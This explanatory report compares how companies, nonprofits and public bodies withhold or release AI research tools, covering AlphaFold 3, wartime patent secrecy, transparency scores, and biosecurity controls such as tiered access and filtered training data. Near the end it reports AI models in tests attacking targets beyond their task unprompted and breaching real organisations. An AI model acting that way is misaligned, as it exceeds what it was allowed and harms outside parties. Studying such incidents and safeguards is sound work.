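| **Revenue** | Competitors and people who have not paid | When the maker has earned its return or rivals have caught up |
| **The public** | Anyone likely to cause harm, including paying customers | When a defence exists or the same ability is freely available elsewhere |
| **The state** | Foreign governments and people without clearance | When rival states have the information or it has lost its military value |

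Keeping something secret can serve several purposes. Suppose a literature assistant refuses questions about making a virus more dangerous, and its maker won't publish the rules its filter applies. This secrecy makes the filter harder to evade, but it also stops a competitor from copying two years of work by biosecurity specialists. A maker worried only about misuse should welcome a trusted laboratory's offer to test the filter in confidence, so one that refuses is probably protecting something else, such as its reputation.

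### AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3 predicts the shapes that proteins form with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Google DeepMind developed it with Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that grew out of DeepMind. The paper, Abramson (2024), appeared online in *Nature* on 8 May 2024 without the program's code. Scientists could instead use a free web server. At first it allowed ten predictions a day and offered only a short list of small molecules, so nobody could use it to see how a new drug candidate might bind to a protein.

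Roland Dunbrack of the Fox Chase Cancer Center in Philadelphia reviewed the AlphaFold 3 paper for *Nature* but could not run the program. He asked for the code repeatedly and never got it, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). He and others sent the journal a protest letter on 14 May, which more than 1,000 people signed, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst*. Stephanie Wankowicz, a computational biologist in San Francisco, told GEN of the paper's claims, "We can't test them. We can't reproduce them."

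The letter had just over 500 signatures when AlphaFold 3's developers promised to release the model for academic use within six months. They did so in November 2024. Anyone could then download the code for non-commercial use, but only scientists with an academic affiliation could get the weights, and only on request, according to *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, a *Nature* report reproduced by Human Progress.

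DeepMind first defended the web server as a balance between research access and its commercial interests. *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, appeared to suggest that biosecurity was also a reason. An ASBMB opinion article, *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, calls that concern understandable but notes that DeepMind never explicitly gave it as the reason. The terms of the later release fit the commercial explanation better, because they excluded a drug company with its own biosecurity staff but let a university student apply for the weights. Reviewing each request might still have stopped some misuse, so safety may have been a secondary purpose.

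DeepMind withheld the program, but its paper described the method in detail, and other groups set about rebuilding it.

| Copy | Maker | First release | Time after the paper | Commercial use at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelixFold3 | Baidu, a company | August 2024 | Just under 4 months | No |
| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery, a company | September 2024 | 4 months | Through its website only |
| Boltz-1 | Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a university | November 2024 | 6 months | Yes |
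| OpenFold3 (preview) | OpenFold Consortium, a nonprofit | October 2025 | Nearly 18 months | Yes |

The companies finished first and the nonprofit last, but the four groups' projects differed somewhat. Boltz-1 came with its training code, so other scientists can retrain the model on their own data, whereas DeepMind released only the code for running AlphaFold 3. The OpenFold Consortium also aimed to reproduce the training, and its preview still fell short of AlphaFold 3 on some kinds of molecule. All four groups could work quickly because most of the training data came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures that governments have helped fund for decades. If DeepMind had trained AlphaFold 3 on its own private measurements, a description of the method would have been much less useful to the four groups.

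The harm from withholding AlphaFold 3 depended on who needed it. Academics waited six months to run it on their own computers and had only the limited server until then. Drug companies waited four months for Chai-1's website and six for Boltz-1, which they could modify and build into their own software. They still have no right to use AlphaFold 3. Readers who wanted to check the paper's claims couldn't do so for the first six months, and by then the field had begun to build on those claims.

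Several teams also spent months rebuilding AlphaFold 3. Some of that work was useful, because some of the copies have more generous terms than the original and anyone can improve them. But fewer people would have had a reason to write them if DeepMind had released AlphaFold 3 under a free licence in May 2024.

Isomorphic Labs has since withheld more. On 10 February 2026, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced its Drug Design Engine, IsoDDE. The company claims IsoDDE more than doubles AlphaFold 3's success rate in predicting how proteins bind to drugs and how antibodies bind to their targets, according to Patsnap Synapse. Clinical Laboratory International notes that the technical report contains test results but few details of the model's design or training. The company already uses the system in its own drug programmes.

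Copying AlphaFold 3 took four to six months. Copying IsoDDE will probably take longer, because a rival cannot rebuild a model from a list of its scores. Scientists also have less influence over the company this time. In 2024 DeepMind wanted a paper in *Nature*, and the protest threatened the credit that came with it. Isomorphic Labs published its 2026 report itself, so no editor or reviewer could ask for more detail.

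### What wartime secrecy orders cost inventors

A government can impose secrecy on a company, a nonprofit or a public institution. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross 2022) studies the largest American example. From July 1940, the US Patent Office could order applicants to keep an invention secret if disclosing it might harm public safety or defence. Examiners sent any application that seemed to matter for defence to specialists from four agencies, and the office issued an order if even one of them recommended it. Applicants got no patent while the order lasted and had no right of appeal. From 1941, they could go to prison for up to two years for revealing the invention. They could offer it to the government, which might pay them later.

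The Patent Office issued about 11,200 of these orders during the war, roughly one for every 25 patents filed. At the height of the war, it held back between a quarter and a third of patents in computing and communications, a category that included radar.

Officials chose the more important inventions for secrecy, and these patents eventually received more than one and a half times as many citations as a typical patent from the same field and year. Simply comparing secret patents with all the others would therefore be misleading. Gross instead used differences in how long patents stayed secret. The Patent Office lifted nearly all the remaining orders on 30 November 1945, so an invention from 1940 could have been secret for five years and one from 1945 for only a few months. For each filing year, he measured the difference in later citations between secret patents and others in the same field,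 then checked whether the early filings had done worse. Patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left alone showed no such pattern.

Long secrecy did reduce later work. Among inventors without a wartime research contract, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive at least one citation than those filed in 1940, which stayed secret longer, and they received about 1.65 times as many citations in total. The difference came mainly from citing inventions filed three or four years later, and then it faded. Gross concludes that a generation of follow-on invention was lost, although the ideas themselves survived. Research on the genes under Celera's licence similarly recovered its pace but did not make up for the lost time.

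Companies that received secrecy orders on a large share of their applications were more likely to stop patenting in the affected field, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Small companies without a government customer accounted for most of it. Gross also searched the product catalogues of the chemical company DuPont for new technical terms from patent titles. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in a typical edition, but almost none of those from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946, though the difference had disappeared by 1949.

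By contrast, Gross found no detectable loss of citations for inventions by wartime research contractors, who could ask permission to share a secret invention with military suppliers. If a government restricted research tools in the same way, small makers outside its programme would probably lose the most and partners inside it the least.

The orders seem to have achieved their aim. Gross tracked 1,143 new terms from wartime patent titles through later patents, and most of them through millions of digitised books. Until 1945, terms from secret patents were no more common than terms from other patents. Their use jumped as soon as the orders ended, which suggests that the secrets had stayed out of print. But this method cannot detect spying, and spies had passed some secrets of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, to the Soviet Union. Gross left out that project's patents because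 most of them stayed secret after 1945.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 made permanent the US government's power to order patent applicants to keep their inventions secret. Orders last a year at a time and can be appealed. Between 2005 and 2015 the Patent Office issued 1,171 orders out of 5.8 million applications, or about one in 5,000. An order can apply to a company, a nonprofit or a university, but only if it applies for a patent. A toolmaker can avoid the risk by keeping its method as a trade secret, but then the public doesn't learn the method either.

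### How much AI companies disclose

AI companies differ greatly in what they publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 of them on 100 yes-or-no questions about their main model. The questions cover the data and computing used to build the model, the model itself, and what happens after its release.

| Company | Score out of 100 | Open weights? |
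|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Yes |
| Writer | 72 | No |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 46 | No |
| Google | 41 | No |
| Amazon | 39 | No |
| OpenAI | 35 | No |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Yes |
| Meta | 31 | Yes |
| Alibaba | 26 | Yes |
| Mistral | 18 | No |
| Midjourney | 14 | No |
| xAI | 14 | No |

The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was 41, down from 58 in 2024, partly because Wan and colleagues kept only nine questions unchanged and made many others stricter. Companies also cooperated less, with 30% of those contacted agreeing to report on themselves, down from 74% a year earlier. Mistral, which sent a report in 2024 but not in 2025, dropped from 55 to 18. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) was still reporting this edition in October 2026.

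Companies are most willing to publish information that helps them sell. Twelve of the 13 companies released evaluations of what their model can do, but only four tested its risks before release and published the results with the model. None disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data. This matters to anyone choosing a model for an AI scientist, because a high score may come partly from answers in that data. Eight companies described how they prevent theft of their models. Anthropic and Google, two of the eight, cite security as a reason to withhold other information, so a company can evidently explain some of its security without weakening it.

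Whether a developer releases its model's weights is a poor guide to how much else it discloses. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all let anyone download their models and still score in the bottom half. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, examined 16 notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none came with the full account of its training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

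The index leaves out nonprofit and academic developers, on the grounds that their practices naturally differ from those of companies, so there is no nonprofit or public average to compare with the company scores. Those scores range from 14 to 95, which shows that being a company does not determine how much a maker reveals. Ai2 publishes the data and code behind its OLMo models, and Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that did the same for a national model. Both would probably do well on the 34 questions about data, computing and other inputs, where companies scored 9 on average. But these are two of the most open makers outside industry, so the fair comparison is with IBM, which answered all 34.

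Some of the index's questions would also need changing for other kinds of maker. A nonprofit that gives its weights away, for example, has no list of its largest business customers. Because the index assesses general models, a literature assistant could be built on a well-documented model and still keep its own search index secret.

### Published results from an unreleased tool

A maker can also publish a tool's output but keep the tool private. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. They were written by the model behind OpenAI's September claim of progress on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Nobody outside the company can use that model. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, but OpenAI says the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

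OpenAI's secrecy hardly hinders checking a result that has a Lean proof, because any mathematician can run the proof through Lean without trusting the company or its model. They still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims, but that usually takes much less time than checking a long argument.

Checking the remaining manuscripts is a lot of work for outsiders. If 300 of them had no formal proof and each took an expert 40 hours, checking them would take 12,000 hours, or six to seven years of full-time work for one person. OpenAI would get the credit for the results that proved correct, even though unpaid reviewers had found the mistakes.

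Outsiders also cannot learn how good the tool is from the manuscripts alone. The model produced manuscripts for 72% of the problems it attempted if it tried 1,000, but for less than 1% if it tried 100,000. A university cannot tell whether such a system would be worth paying for without knowing how many attempts failed, how much the computing cost and what help people gave, if any. Mathematicians have no say in which problems the tool works on, and a doctoral student who has spent three years on one of the 722 questions cannot use it to find a new one.

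Keeping the model private could protect OpenAI's revenue, the public or both. A company gains from a research system that its competitors lack, and a model this good at mathematics might also be good at breaking into computers. The test from this section's opening table applies here. If OpenAI is worried about misuse, it could let a few vetted mathematicians use the model under supervision. If it refuses even them but keeps using the model in its own work, commercial advantage becomes the more likely reason.

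### Nonprofits and governments keep secrets too

An American charity's public tax return doesn't have to include anything about how its tool works, so a nonprofit can be less open than people expect. People often assume that nonprofits and public bodies will be open because they have no profits to protect.

Some nonprofits withhold their tools on principle. When Coordinal was still planning to be a nonprofit, it intended to keep its core software private, and Resolution reviews its work for dual-use risks before publishing it. These precautions are reasonable, but they have a drawback similar to the one Gross found. Makers who vet their users admit people they already know, so a capable researcher at an obscure university may never get access. A nonprofit can also have selfish reasons for secrecy. If its next grant depends on being ahead of other groups, it gains from holding back a dataset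 for a year.

Public bodies have to disclose more than companies or nonprofits. Under the US Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask a federal agency for its records, and the agency must give a legal reason for refusing. The act's nine exemptions include one for classified information and another for trade secrets and confidential commercial information that an agency has received from a company. When the US government hires a company to build its tools, as it is doing for much of the Genesis Mission, the second exemption lets the agency withhold the contractor's commercial secrets even though the public paid for the tool.

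Separately, a 2009 executive order lets US officials classify scientific and technological information if they can identify how its disclosure could reasonably damage national security. They may not classify information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, and they may not classify basic research that has no clear connection to national security. But officials make the first decision about whether they have kept to these limits, judges usually defer to them, and outsiders cannot challenge the classification of records they don't know exist.

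The rules on nuclear weapons are stricter. The Atomic Energy Act treats information about their design as secret from the moment it exists, and the US government maintains that this applies even if a private person worked it out. An AI scientist at a university could therefore generate a restricted document without anyone deciding to classify it. The Department of Energy, which enforces these rules, also runs the Genesis platform.

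Governments can also exempt a particular body from disclosure rules. When Britain created ARIA, the agency that now pays teams to develop AI scientists, it exempted the agency from the Freedom of Information Act so that requests would not burden a small staff. ARIA publishes a good deal about its projects, but a researcher who wants to know why it rejected 233 of the 245 proposals to this programme has no right under that act to see the records. A British university that won one of the 12 grants must answer such requests, even though ARIA need not.

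### What an outside auditor could verify

An auditor may want to know whether a research tool's safeguards work and whether its maker has been honest about what it withholds. The evidence she can see depends partly on the maker's legal form and partly on what the maker has published.

| Maker | What she can check without its permission | What she can check only with its cooperation |
|---|---|---|
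| **Company or PBC** | The product, as any customer can use it; financial accounts if the company is listed | Training data, internal tools, safety tests, records of misuse |
| **Nonprofit** | The product and the annual tax return | The same as for a company |
| **Public institution** | The product, budgets, contracts and other records she can request | Classified work, for which she also needs clearance, and contractors' trade secrets |
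| **Any maker that publishes data, code and weights** | The model itself, which she can inspect, rerun and retrain | Records of who uses the maker's own service, and for what |

Publication in the last row makes the auditor's work much easier, but the maker gives up some control over misuse. A maker can still publish one version of a model and run another on its servers, so the auditor would need access to the servers to be sure that the two match.

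Public institutions have an advantage over companies and nonprofits because government inspectors can examine their secret work without being invited. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, and the inspectors general inside federal departments can examine classified programmes and publish a summary that leaves out the secrets, though they answer to the same state whose secrets they are inspecting. A private auditor usually needs an invitation from the company or nonprofit, which can also limit what she says afterwards. Her contract should therefore let her publish her conclusions even where she cannot publish the evidence.

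Once inside, she can test a claim that the maker withholds a tool for safety by asking for a list of everyone who applied to use it, with each decision and the reason for it. If the maker turned down a careful academic who works with a competitor and admitted a careless customer who paid well, safety was not the main consideration.

Internal tools are the hardest to audit because an auditor may not know they exist, but computing records can help her find them. If a maker bought 100 million hours of processor time in a year, and its declared models and customers account for only 80 million, she can ask what used the rest. This check would not reveal a small tool like Munin, which runs on a single graphics card, but a model that can write hundreds of mathematics papers would be difficult to hide.

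## Which form limits harmful use better

At Ought's public question session in August 2022, sceptics worried that a tool for better reasoning would also help hostile people. Ought replied that it could monitor and restrict use. It thought misuse was easier to deal with than alignment because misuse resembles problems people already face, and that Elicit could help judge whether a request was misuse. Ought conceded that controlling misuse might eventually take a lot of resources, and that what counts as misuse depends on someone's values. In practice, those are the values of whoever controls the organisation that makes the tool.

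A participant then asked whether Ought would reconsider the product if it could not monitor its users. No maker that publishes its model's weights can monitor the model's users.

Another participant raised a milder misuse, searching only for evidence that supports what one already believes. Ought wanted to help people who do this by accident, so Elicit showed them papers that reached different conclusions and did not favour papers just because others had cited them. Ought had less to offer against people who do it on purpose. It expected Elicit to give them a slight advantage at first, and later no more than similar search tools would.

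In other replies, Ought's co-founder stuhlmueller said he wanted careless people to use Elicit because it would help them notice more of the unintended consequences of their plans. To guard against hostile people, he relied on monitoring and on choosing whom to work with. He also argued that if Elicit were useful enough to speed up the development of more capable AI, it would have to be very useful for safety research too. Ought meant to favour safety research further by concentrating on safety researchers, though he admitted it was "not doing this very well today".

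### When protection and danger both come sooner

The argument that benefits and harms grow together leaves out which comes first. Suppose protective work, such as developing a broad vaccine, will take 10 more years and a hazardous capability will take 8. The hazard would then exist for two years without the protection. A tool that doubles the speed of both would bring the protection forward to year 5 and the hazard to year 4. The hazard would still come first, but the unprotected period would shrink to one year, which supports Ought's view.

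A tool that doubles the speed of research does not speed up legislation. If a government needs 6 years to pass and enforce a law that contains the hazard, then without the tool the law would arrive two years before the hazard and prevent the dangerous period entirely. With the tool, the law arrives two years after the hazard, when the vaccine already exists. The tool therefore removes a year of danger if no law is coming and adds a year if one is.

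| What the tool speeds up | Protection arrives | Hazard arrives | Dangerous period without a law | Dangerous period with a law in year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Year 10 | Year 8 | 2 years | None |
| Both, twofold | Year 5 | Year 4 | 1 year | 1 year |
| Both, twofold, except for 4 years of trials and manufacturing | Year 7 | Year 4 | 3 years | 2 years |
| Protection threefold, hazard twofold | Year 3.3 | Year 4 | None | None |

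The third row is probably the most realistic for medicine. A literature assistant can shorten the search for a vaccine but not the months a trial must wait to see who falls ill. If such waiting takes up more than 2 of the 10 years, a tool that doubles the speed of everything else lengthens the dangerous period. In the simple case, where the tool speeds up every step, protection comes first only if its speedup is more than 1.25 times the hazard's.

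### Speeding up protection first

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) argues for creating such a difference deliberately. It argues that for existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term future, even a small speed-up could matter if it means a defence arrives before the danger rather than after it. Its examples include systems that detect a spreading virus early, software that helps rivals negotiate, and automated AI safety research. Cotton-Barratt was one of the three Ought directors who approved the sale of Elicit.

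A group can speed up an application by collecting data for it, building software around existing models, or making it easier for institutions to adopt. It can also persuade whoever controls large amounts of computing to use some of it for protection. One organisation can usually do this alone, while delaying a dangerous application may require many to agree. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect companies to build the most profitable applications soon anyway, so outside help might speed those up by only weeks or months. Such help might bring applications with weaker commercial demand forward by many months or even years.

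That points towards donors and governments as funders. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) takes a similar view of alignment. It advises funders who act in the public interest to choose the work with the highest ratio of risk reduction to added usefulness, because companies already pay to make AI more useful.

Guest and colleagues also warn of a "dangerous valley", in which partial progress on safety makes matters worse. Suppose a model's release would bring its maker a benefit of 10, nobody else would benefit, and the maker would bear a tenth of any harm. If the expected harm is 200, the maker's share is 20, so it doesn't release the model. If safety work cuts the expected harm to 80, the maker's share falls to 8, so it releases the model and leaves society worse off by 70. A public institution that bore more of the harm would wait until the expected harm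 was lower, provided its government took harm to the people at risk into account.

Opponents of speeding up safety research argue that the skills an AI system needs for alignment research, such as good judgement on messy questions without known answers, are largely the skills it needs to build stronger AI. Techniques also spread beyond their first use. Asking a model to think step by step, which looked like a small trick for getting better answers, worked in many fields and helped lead to today's reasoning models. Faster progress also leaves less time for work that takes years even with better tools, such as agreeing on ways to verify how countries use their computing power. And an AI system that is good at alignment research is of limited use until people have grounds to trust it, which may be harder to establish than the research skill itself.

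Supporters sometimes reply that AI companies spend so much on capabilities that a small outside group can hardly add to them. This is difficult to reconcile with the view that the same group can make rapid progress on reasoning skills because the companies have neglected those skills.

Both sides' arguments depend on how narrow the tool is. Software that monitors hospital data for new viruses helps defenders far more than attackers. The maker of a general literature assistant can do much less to favor defenders. It can serve protective researchers first and build the features they ask for, but it cannot build a search engine that works only for them, so it has to rely on controlling who uses the tool and how.

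### What each control costs

NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, distinguishes guardrails built into a biological tool from managed access, which gives different people different ways to use the tool. A toolmaker has five main controls of these two kinds.

| Control | Main cost | Maker best able to pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Leaving risky data out of training** | A less useful model for legitimate scientists in that field | A nonprofit or public laboratory, which loses no sales |
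| **Keeping the model on its own servers** | Computing bills for as long as people use the tool, and less follow-on research | A company, which can charge, or a public body with a lasting budget |
| **Checking who users are** | Staff time, delays, and the loss of capable people without the right credentials | A public institution, which can consult government records |
| **Monitoring use** | Specialists, reviewers and users' privacy | A large maker of any form |
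| **Tiered access** | Identity checks, several versions to maintain, and lost sales | A large company or a public institution |

Hosting the tool, the second control, makes the last three much easier, but someone has to pay for computing every month. A university team may have nobody to do so once its grant ends. Publishing the weights is then the cheapest way to keep the tool available, even if the team is worried about misuse.

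Monitoring costs much less per user when an assistant has more users. Suppose an assistant has a million users, 100 of whom mean harm, and its filter flags 95% of those and 1% of everyone else. The filter flags about 10,100 people, and fewer than one in a hundred of them means harm. If a reviewer takes 15 minutes on each at $60 an hour, the reviews cost about $150,000 a year. Three specialists to design and test the filter might cost another $600,000, bringing the total to 75 cents per user. With 10,000 users and the same three specialists, the total would be about $60 per user.

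Resolution's founders made the same point about security, whose cost a large organisation can spread over many projects. Being a company doesn't give a small maker this advantage. A government or donor could provide much of it by paying for a screening service shared by small makers.

NTI published a scheme for tiered access by Carter and Butchello (2026), *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*. NTI's *Safeguarding against global catastrophe* lists the scheme's elements as risk levels, tiers of access, and ways to verify that a user is legitimate. In a simple version, anyone could use an AI scientist to search published papers, a verified researcher could also use it to design proteins, and only a laboratory with the right safety approval could use it to work on pathogens. The maker has to judge each function's risk before assigning it a tier, which is hard to do for a general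 literature assistant.

Tools that run experiments need limits on the software as well as on its users. Jimenez and colleagues call for explicit boundaries on what an agent may do, a record of its actions, and points where a person must approve the next step. They consider loosely worded instructions to the agent an inadequate safeguard.

### Who uses these controls

Most makers of biological AI models report no safeguards. *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025) found that fewer than 3% of more than 360 models had any, such as filtered training data, a risk evaluation, refusals or access controls. The most capable models, including ESM3 and AlphaFold 3, tended to have more.

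In *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, their organisation, the research group Epoch AI, later surveyed 1,196 models released since September 2024 and found documented safeguards in 3.2% of them. The share was 95% among frontier language models (the most advanced general ones) and 1.4% among the rest. Of the 72 models Epoch AI classed as "notable", by criteria such as citations and the developer's reputation, 35% had safeguards. If every frontier language model was on the notable list, these percentages imply roughly the following numbers.

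| Type of model | Models | With a documented safeguard | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier language models | 22 | 21 | 95% |
| Other notable models | 50 | 4 | 8% |
| All the rest | 1,124 | 13 | 1% |

Prominent biology models therefore seem more likely to have safeguards than obscure ones, though four models are too few to rely on. Frontier language models also tend to have different safeguards from other models. Nearly all of those with safeguards filter requests or answers during use, and 62% restrict access. Among the other models with safeguards, only about one in 17 filters requests or answers, while about six in 17 were trained on data that excluded dangerous sequences.

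Epoch AI found that universities build most biological models and that companies are far more prominent among the notable ones. It did not compare safeguards by type of developer, so we don't know from its survey whether companies' biology models are more likely to have safeguards than universities' models. That comparison should be possible for the roughly 72% of models with information on who built them. Epoch AI removed the safeguard details from its public database but offers them to people with a legitimate interest, a form of tiered access.

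The low percentages also exaggerate the neglect, because many biological models can do little harm and need no safeguard. RAND, an American research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, built an index that accounts for this by rating how dangerous each tool is. They considered more than 1,100 tools from 76 countries and assessed 57 of the most advanced. They rated 13 "red", meaning a high priority for action, and 15 "amber", meaning a case-by-case review. About half of the 57 needed no immediate action.

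More than 60% of the red tools, or at least eight, are open source, according to *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026). Zakaria adds that many biological tools need only modest computing and open data. Restrictions on exports of advanced chips may slow the training of the largest language models, but they would therefore do little to stop someone from building a biological tool of this kind.

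The published index results do not group the tools by type of maker either, but RAND researcher Steph Guerra has compared them informally. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), she says that many drug and biotechnology companies' tools are proprietary, so access to them is already restricted. Open tools worry her more, including those from universities and research institutes. On this account, companies limit harmful use better mainly as a by-product of keeping their tools secret to protect revenue. If selling a tool widely becomes more profitable than keeping it secret, the company has no commercial reason to turn away a customer it should distrust.

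University teams rarely employ biosecurity specialists, and RAND is preparing a risk calculator for them. *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes how developers will enter a model's features and release plans and receive an estimate of its risk and suggested safeguards. Using the calculator will be voluntary, and RAND says a result will not certify that a tool is safe.

### Evo 2 and ESM3

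Two of the best-known biology models, Evo 2 and ESM3, allow a closer comparison of forms. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit, built Evo 2, and EvolutionaryScale built ESM3 while it was still a company. Both organizations published their models' weights, and both left certain sequences from viruses and other pathogens out of the training data for the published versions. Epoch AI lists Evo 2 among the few biology models whose makers assessed the risks and tested for dangerous abilities before release.

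Arc published its full model, while EvolutionaryScale published a small version of ESM3 and kept larger ones on its own servers. Hosting gave EvolutionaryScale more control over its strongest models and a product to sell. Arc had no such product to protect, so it could share its best model, but it then relied almost entirely on the safeguards it had put in place before release.

Filtering certain viruses out of a model's training data requires no staff after the release, which suits a nonprofit with a fixed grant. It also makes the model less useful to scientists with legitimate reasons to study those viruses, because the model contains less information about them. The filtering may not last, since Epoch AI warns that people who have a model's weights can sometimes undo what its maker did. Epoch AI did not test how well any safeguard works.

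The nonprofit and the company used the same control on the models they published, and the company had an additional control on the models it did not publish. This suggests that how a model was released mattered more than the developer's legal form, though the legal form influenced how it was released. EvolutionaryScale later moved to the nonprofit Biohub, so comparing the safeguards on Biohub's ESM models with those on ESM3 would test this further. Much of the team stayed the same while the legal form changed, although the budget changed too.

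### Whether to publish the weights

Supporters of open weights point to what others can build with them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects on the software platform GitHub in 2024, almost twice as many as a year earlier, with many new contributors in Asia, Africa and Latin America. The paper acknowledges that direct evidence of economic benefits is limited. The Celera case is better evidence that restrictions hold back follow-on research. Open weights also let a hospital run an assistant like Munin without sending patients' data to anyone.

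However, once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them. Users can also weaken the model's safeguards without meaning to when they adapt it to their own work, and standard tests may not detect this. Licences are a weak substitute for control. Özcan and colleagues mention reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models even though the licence forbade it.

They reject a general rule for or against openness and propose that makers open a model in stages, as evidence of its safety accumulates. Waiting can be worthwhile even if a tool is probably harmless. Suppose open weights would bring 10 units of benefit a year for five years, and a hosted version 4 units a year. Assume also a 2% chance that the tool has an undiscovered ability that would do 2,000 units of harm if the weights were public. Publishing at once is worth 50 − 40 = 10. Hosting the tool for a year,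 testing it, and publishing only if it proves safe is worth about 43.5, assuming that the tests find any danger and that hosting prevents the harm. Publishing at once is better only if the chance of danger is below about 0.3%. The chance is surely lower than that for a program that classifies galaxies, but it may not be for some of RAND's red tools.

Waiting costs a company little because it earns money from the hosted version in the meantime. A university group has to find funding to wait, and its scientists have a reason to release sooner because they get credit for publishing. Funders who want universities to wait would have to pay for the year of hosting and testing.

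Holding back one model may only delay the danger, because others catch up. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 Epoch AI estimate that open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, and rivals rebuilt much of AlphaFold 3 in less time than that. The delay is still useful if defenders use it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, experts considered a future in which AI had enabled some non-experts to make live influenza virus. They expected the risk to fall if frontier models had closed weights and stronger safeguards, and if companies that make DNA to order had to screen their customers. Mandatory screening protects people even from models that are already public, and it doesn't require toolmakers to agree.

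### Restricted access to Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra

The leading AI companies have gone furthest with tiers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) reports that all members of this industry body have published frameworks that commit them to safeguards once tests suggest a model could enable extreme harm. Each company writes its own framework and can change it.

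In September 2026, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber capability, then released different versions to different people. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and its Daybreak programme is to offer wider access with looser cyber safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities. Few universities could maintain several versions of one model in this way.

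Anthropic likewise restricted Claude Mythos 5. Its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", although Anthropic judged that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. These actors are the most able to pass an identity check or steal the weights, so a model with this risk needs strong security as well as careful vetting.

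Evo 2 and ESM3 had protections that their developers had to choose before publication. OpenAI and Anthropic can quickly change a filter, move a customer to another tier or close an account. They can also reserve sensitive abilities for approved defenders, whereas filtering the training data removes those abilities for everyone. The drawback is that the companies decide who counts as a defender.

Restricting who can use a model does not limit what the model does by itself. When the UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Astra with its cyber filters off, the model attacked targets outside its task in 29.2% of simulated runs without being asked to. The figure for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The most trusted users get the fewest filters, so they most need the boundaries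 and approval points that Jimenez and colleagues describe.

Tiers also do not protect outsiders from the developer's own tests. Mythos 5 was one of the models that breached real organisations during Anthropic's faulty evaluations, and a malicious software package it made ran on 15 systems, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A public or nonprofit laboratory that ran an agent this powerful would face the same danger.

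### Form, size or mode of release

How a tool is released best predicts which controls its maker can still use afterward, partly by definition, since nobody can monitor a model that runs on someone else's computer. The maker's size better predicts whether it can afford specialists, reviewers and security. Legal form matters less directly, by affecting whether the maker can charge for a hosted service, whether its staff gain from publishing, and who can overrule its managers when a dangerous customer offers a lot of money.

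Being a company does not guarantee that a developer will limit harmful use. BlueDot Impact's *How AI could enable catastrophic pandemics* (2025) reports that Chinese language models complied with 94% of malicious requests and American models with 8%, though companies built most of the leading models in both countries. The difference might come from national rules, public pressure, the companies' own priorities or the way the test worked.

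Either mode or size could explain Epoch AI's figures, but the figures cannot show which matters more. Frontier language models are expensive and general-purpose, most come from large companies that run them as a service, and governments watch them closely. Most of the other models in the survey are small, specialised and academic. The difference between 95% and 1.4% could come from any of these features. The surveys also record what makers say they do, not how well it works, and they mostly miss the tools that drug companies keep private.

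To separate the causes, researchers could record who made each of RAND's red and amber tools, how large the maker is and how it released the tool, then have independent testers check the safeguards. The results would be rough with only 28 such tools, but a few hosted tools from universities and a few open ones from large companies would be more informative than many more harmless models.

The best place for controls may also be shifting from specialised tools to general AI agents. Most biological design tools are open source and lack guardrails, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. In the same article, Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience predicts that people will soon ask general AI agents their biology questions, and the agents will run the specialised tools and explain the results. The developer of a hosted agent would then see the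 whole request, while a toolmaker would see only its own part, or nothing if the agent had downloaded the tool. Elicit already connects to other companies' agents, so the monitoring that Ought promised in 2022 depends partly on firms that Elicit does not control.
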